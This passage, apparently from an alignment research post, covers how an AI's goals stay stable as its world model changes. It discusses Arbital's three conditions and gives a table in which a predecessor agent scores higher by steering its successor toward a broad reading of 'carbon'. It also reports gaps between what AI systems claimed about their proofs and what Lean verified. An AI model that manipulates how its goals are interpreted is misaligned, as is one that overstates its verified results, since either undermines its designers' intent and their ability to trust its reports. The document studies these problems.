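The predecessor can state this condition without understanding *Y*, since it only reads the adviser's estimate as a number. It can also test the condition on stones it can examine itself. To rely on the condition elsewhere, it needs a reason to believe that *Y* still tracks diamond when nobody can check.

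Demski and Berns's results are provisional. AI systems, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, did much of the mathematics and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. When Demski wrote the post, he had not read the Lean proofs or the formal theorem statements, and he had already found several large gaps between what the AI systems claimed and what Lean had verified. He also says the setup leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions. It covers only the goal that designers should train a system to pursue, not whether the training would succeed.

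### Arbital's three conditions

Instead of a finished utility function, a predecessor could hand over a program that searches each new world model for the valued things. Write I(M) for the utility function that this program returns when it examines model M. Arbital lists three results that would show such an agent to be stable:

1. The identification program can tile wherever an ordinary utility function can.
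2. The agent has no motive to influence what the program identifies.
3. The agent treats the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact, not as something that its future decisions will settle.

The first condition is hard to meet without violating the second. Suppose the predecessor's model is M₀, its successor's will be M₁, I(M₀) counts all carbon, and I(M₁) counts only carbon-12. If the predecessor judges everything by I(M₀), it will want its successor to keep I(M₀) and delete the program, so the program does not tile. If its goal were instead to maximise whatever I(M₁) turned out to be, it would keep the program but would have a reason to influence M₁.

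The earlier choice between plan A and plan B shows how the third condition could help. Suppose the predecessor thinks the programmers were equally likely to have meant the broad or the narrow reading of "carbon". It can train its successor on data that leads to the broad reading, on data that leads to the narrow one, or on records that show which one the programmers meant.

| Training data | Expected score if the goal is whatever the successor identifies | Expected score if the programmers' meaning is already settled |
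|---|---|---|
| Leads to the broad reading | 120 | 75 |
| Leads to the narrow reading | 100 | 100 |
| Reveals the programmers' meaning | 110 | 110 |

Steering the successor towards the broad reading scores higher in the first column, and using the records scores higher in the second. If the meaning is already settled, the choice of data cannot change it, so biasing the successor would only make it more likely to choose the wrong plan.

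This works only if there is a fact about what the programmers meant. If they had never heard of isotopes, they may have had no view about carbon-14. A theorem could refer instead to what they would have said if someone had explained isotopes to them on the day they wrote the goal, but their answer might depend on the explanation. The successor would also have to find the relevant people and records in its own model.

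The third condition also fits poorly with updateless agents. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box are a historical fact, but an updateless agent still chooses as though its policy, which the predictor foresaw, helped determine them. Programmers who write a goal may likewise predict how the agent will interpret it and choose their words accordingly. An updateless agent could then treat its way of interpreting the goal as one of the causes of what they wrote. For such an agent, the theorem would have to show both that the boundaries were settled in the past and that they did not depend on anyone's prediction of the agent's policy.
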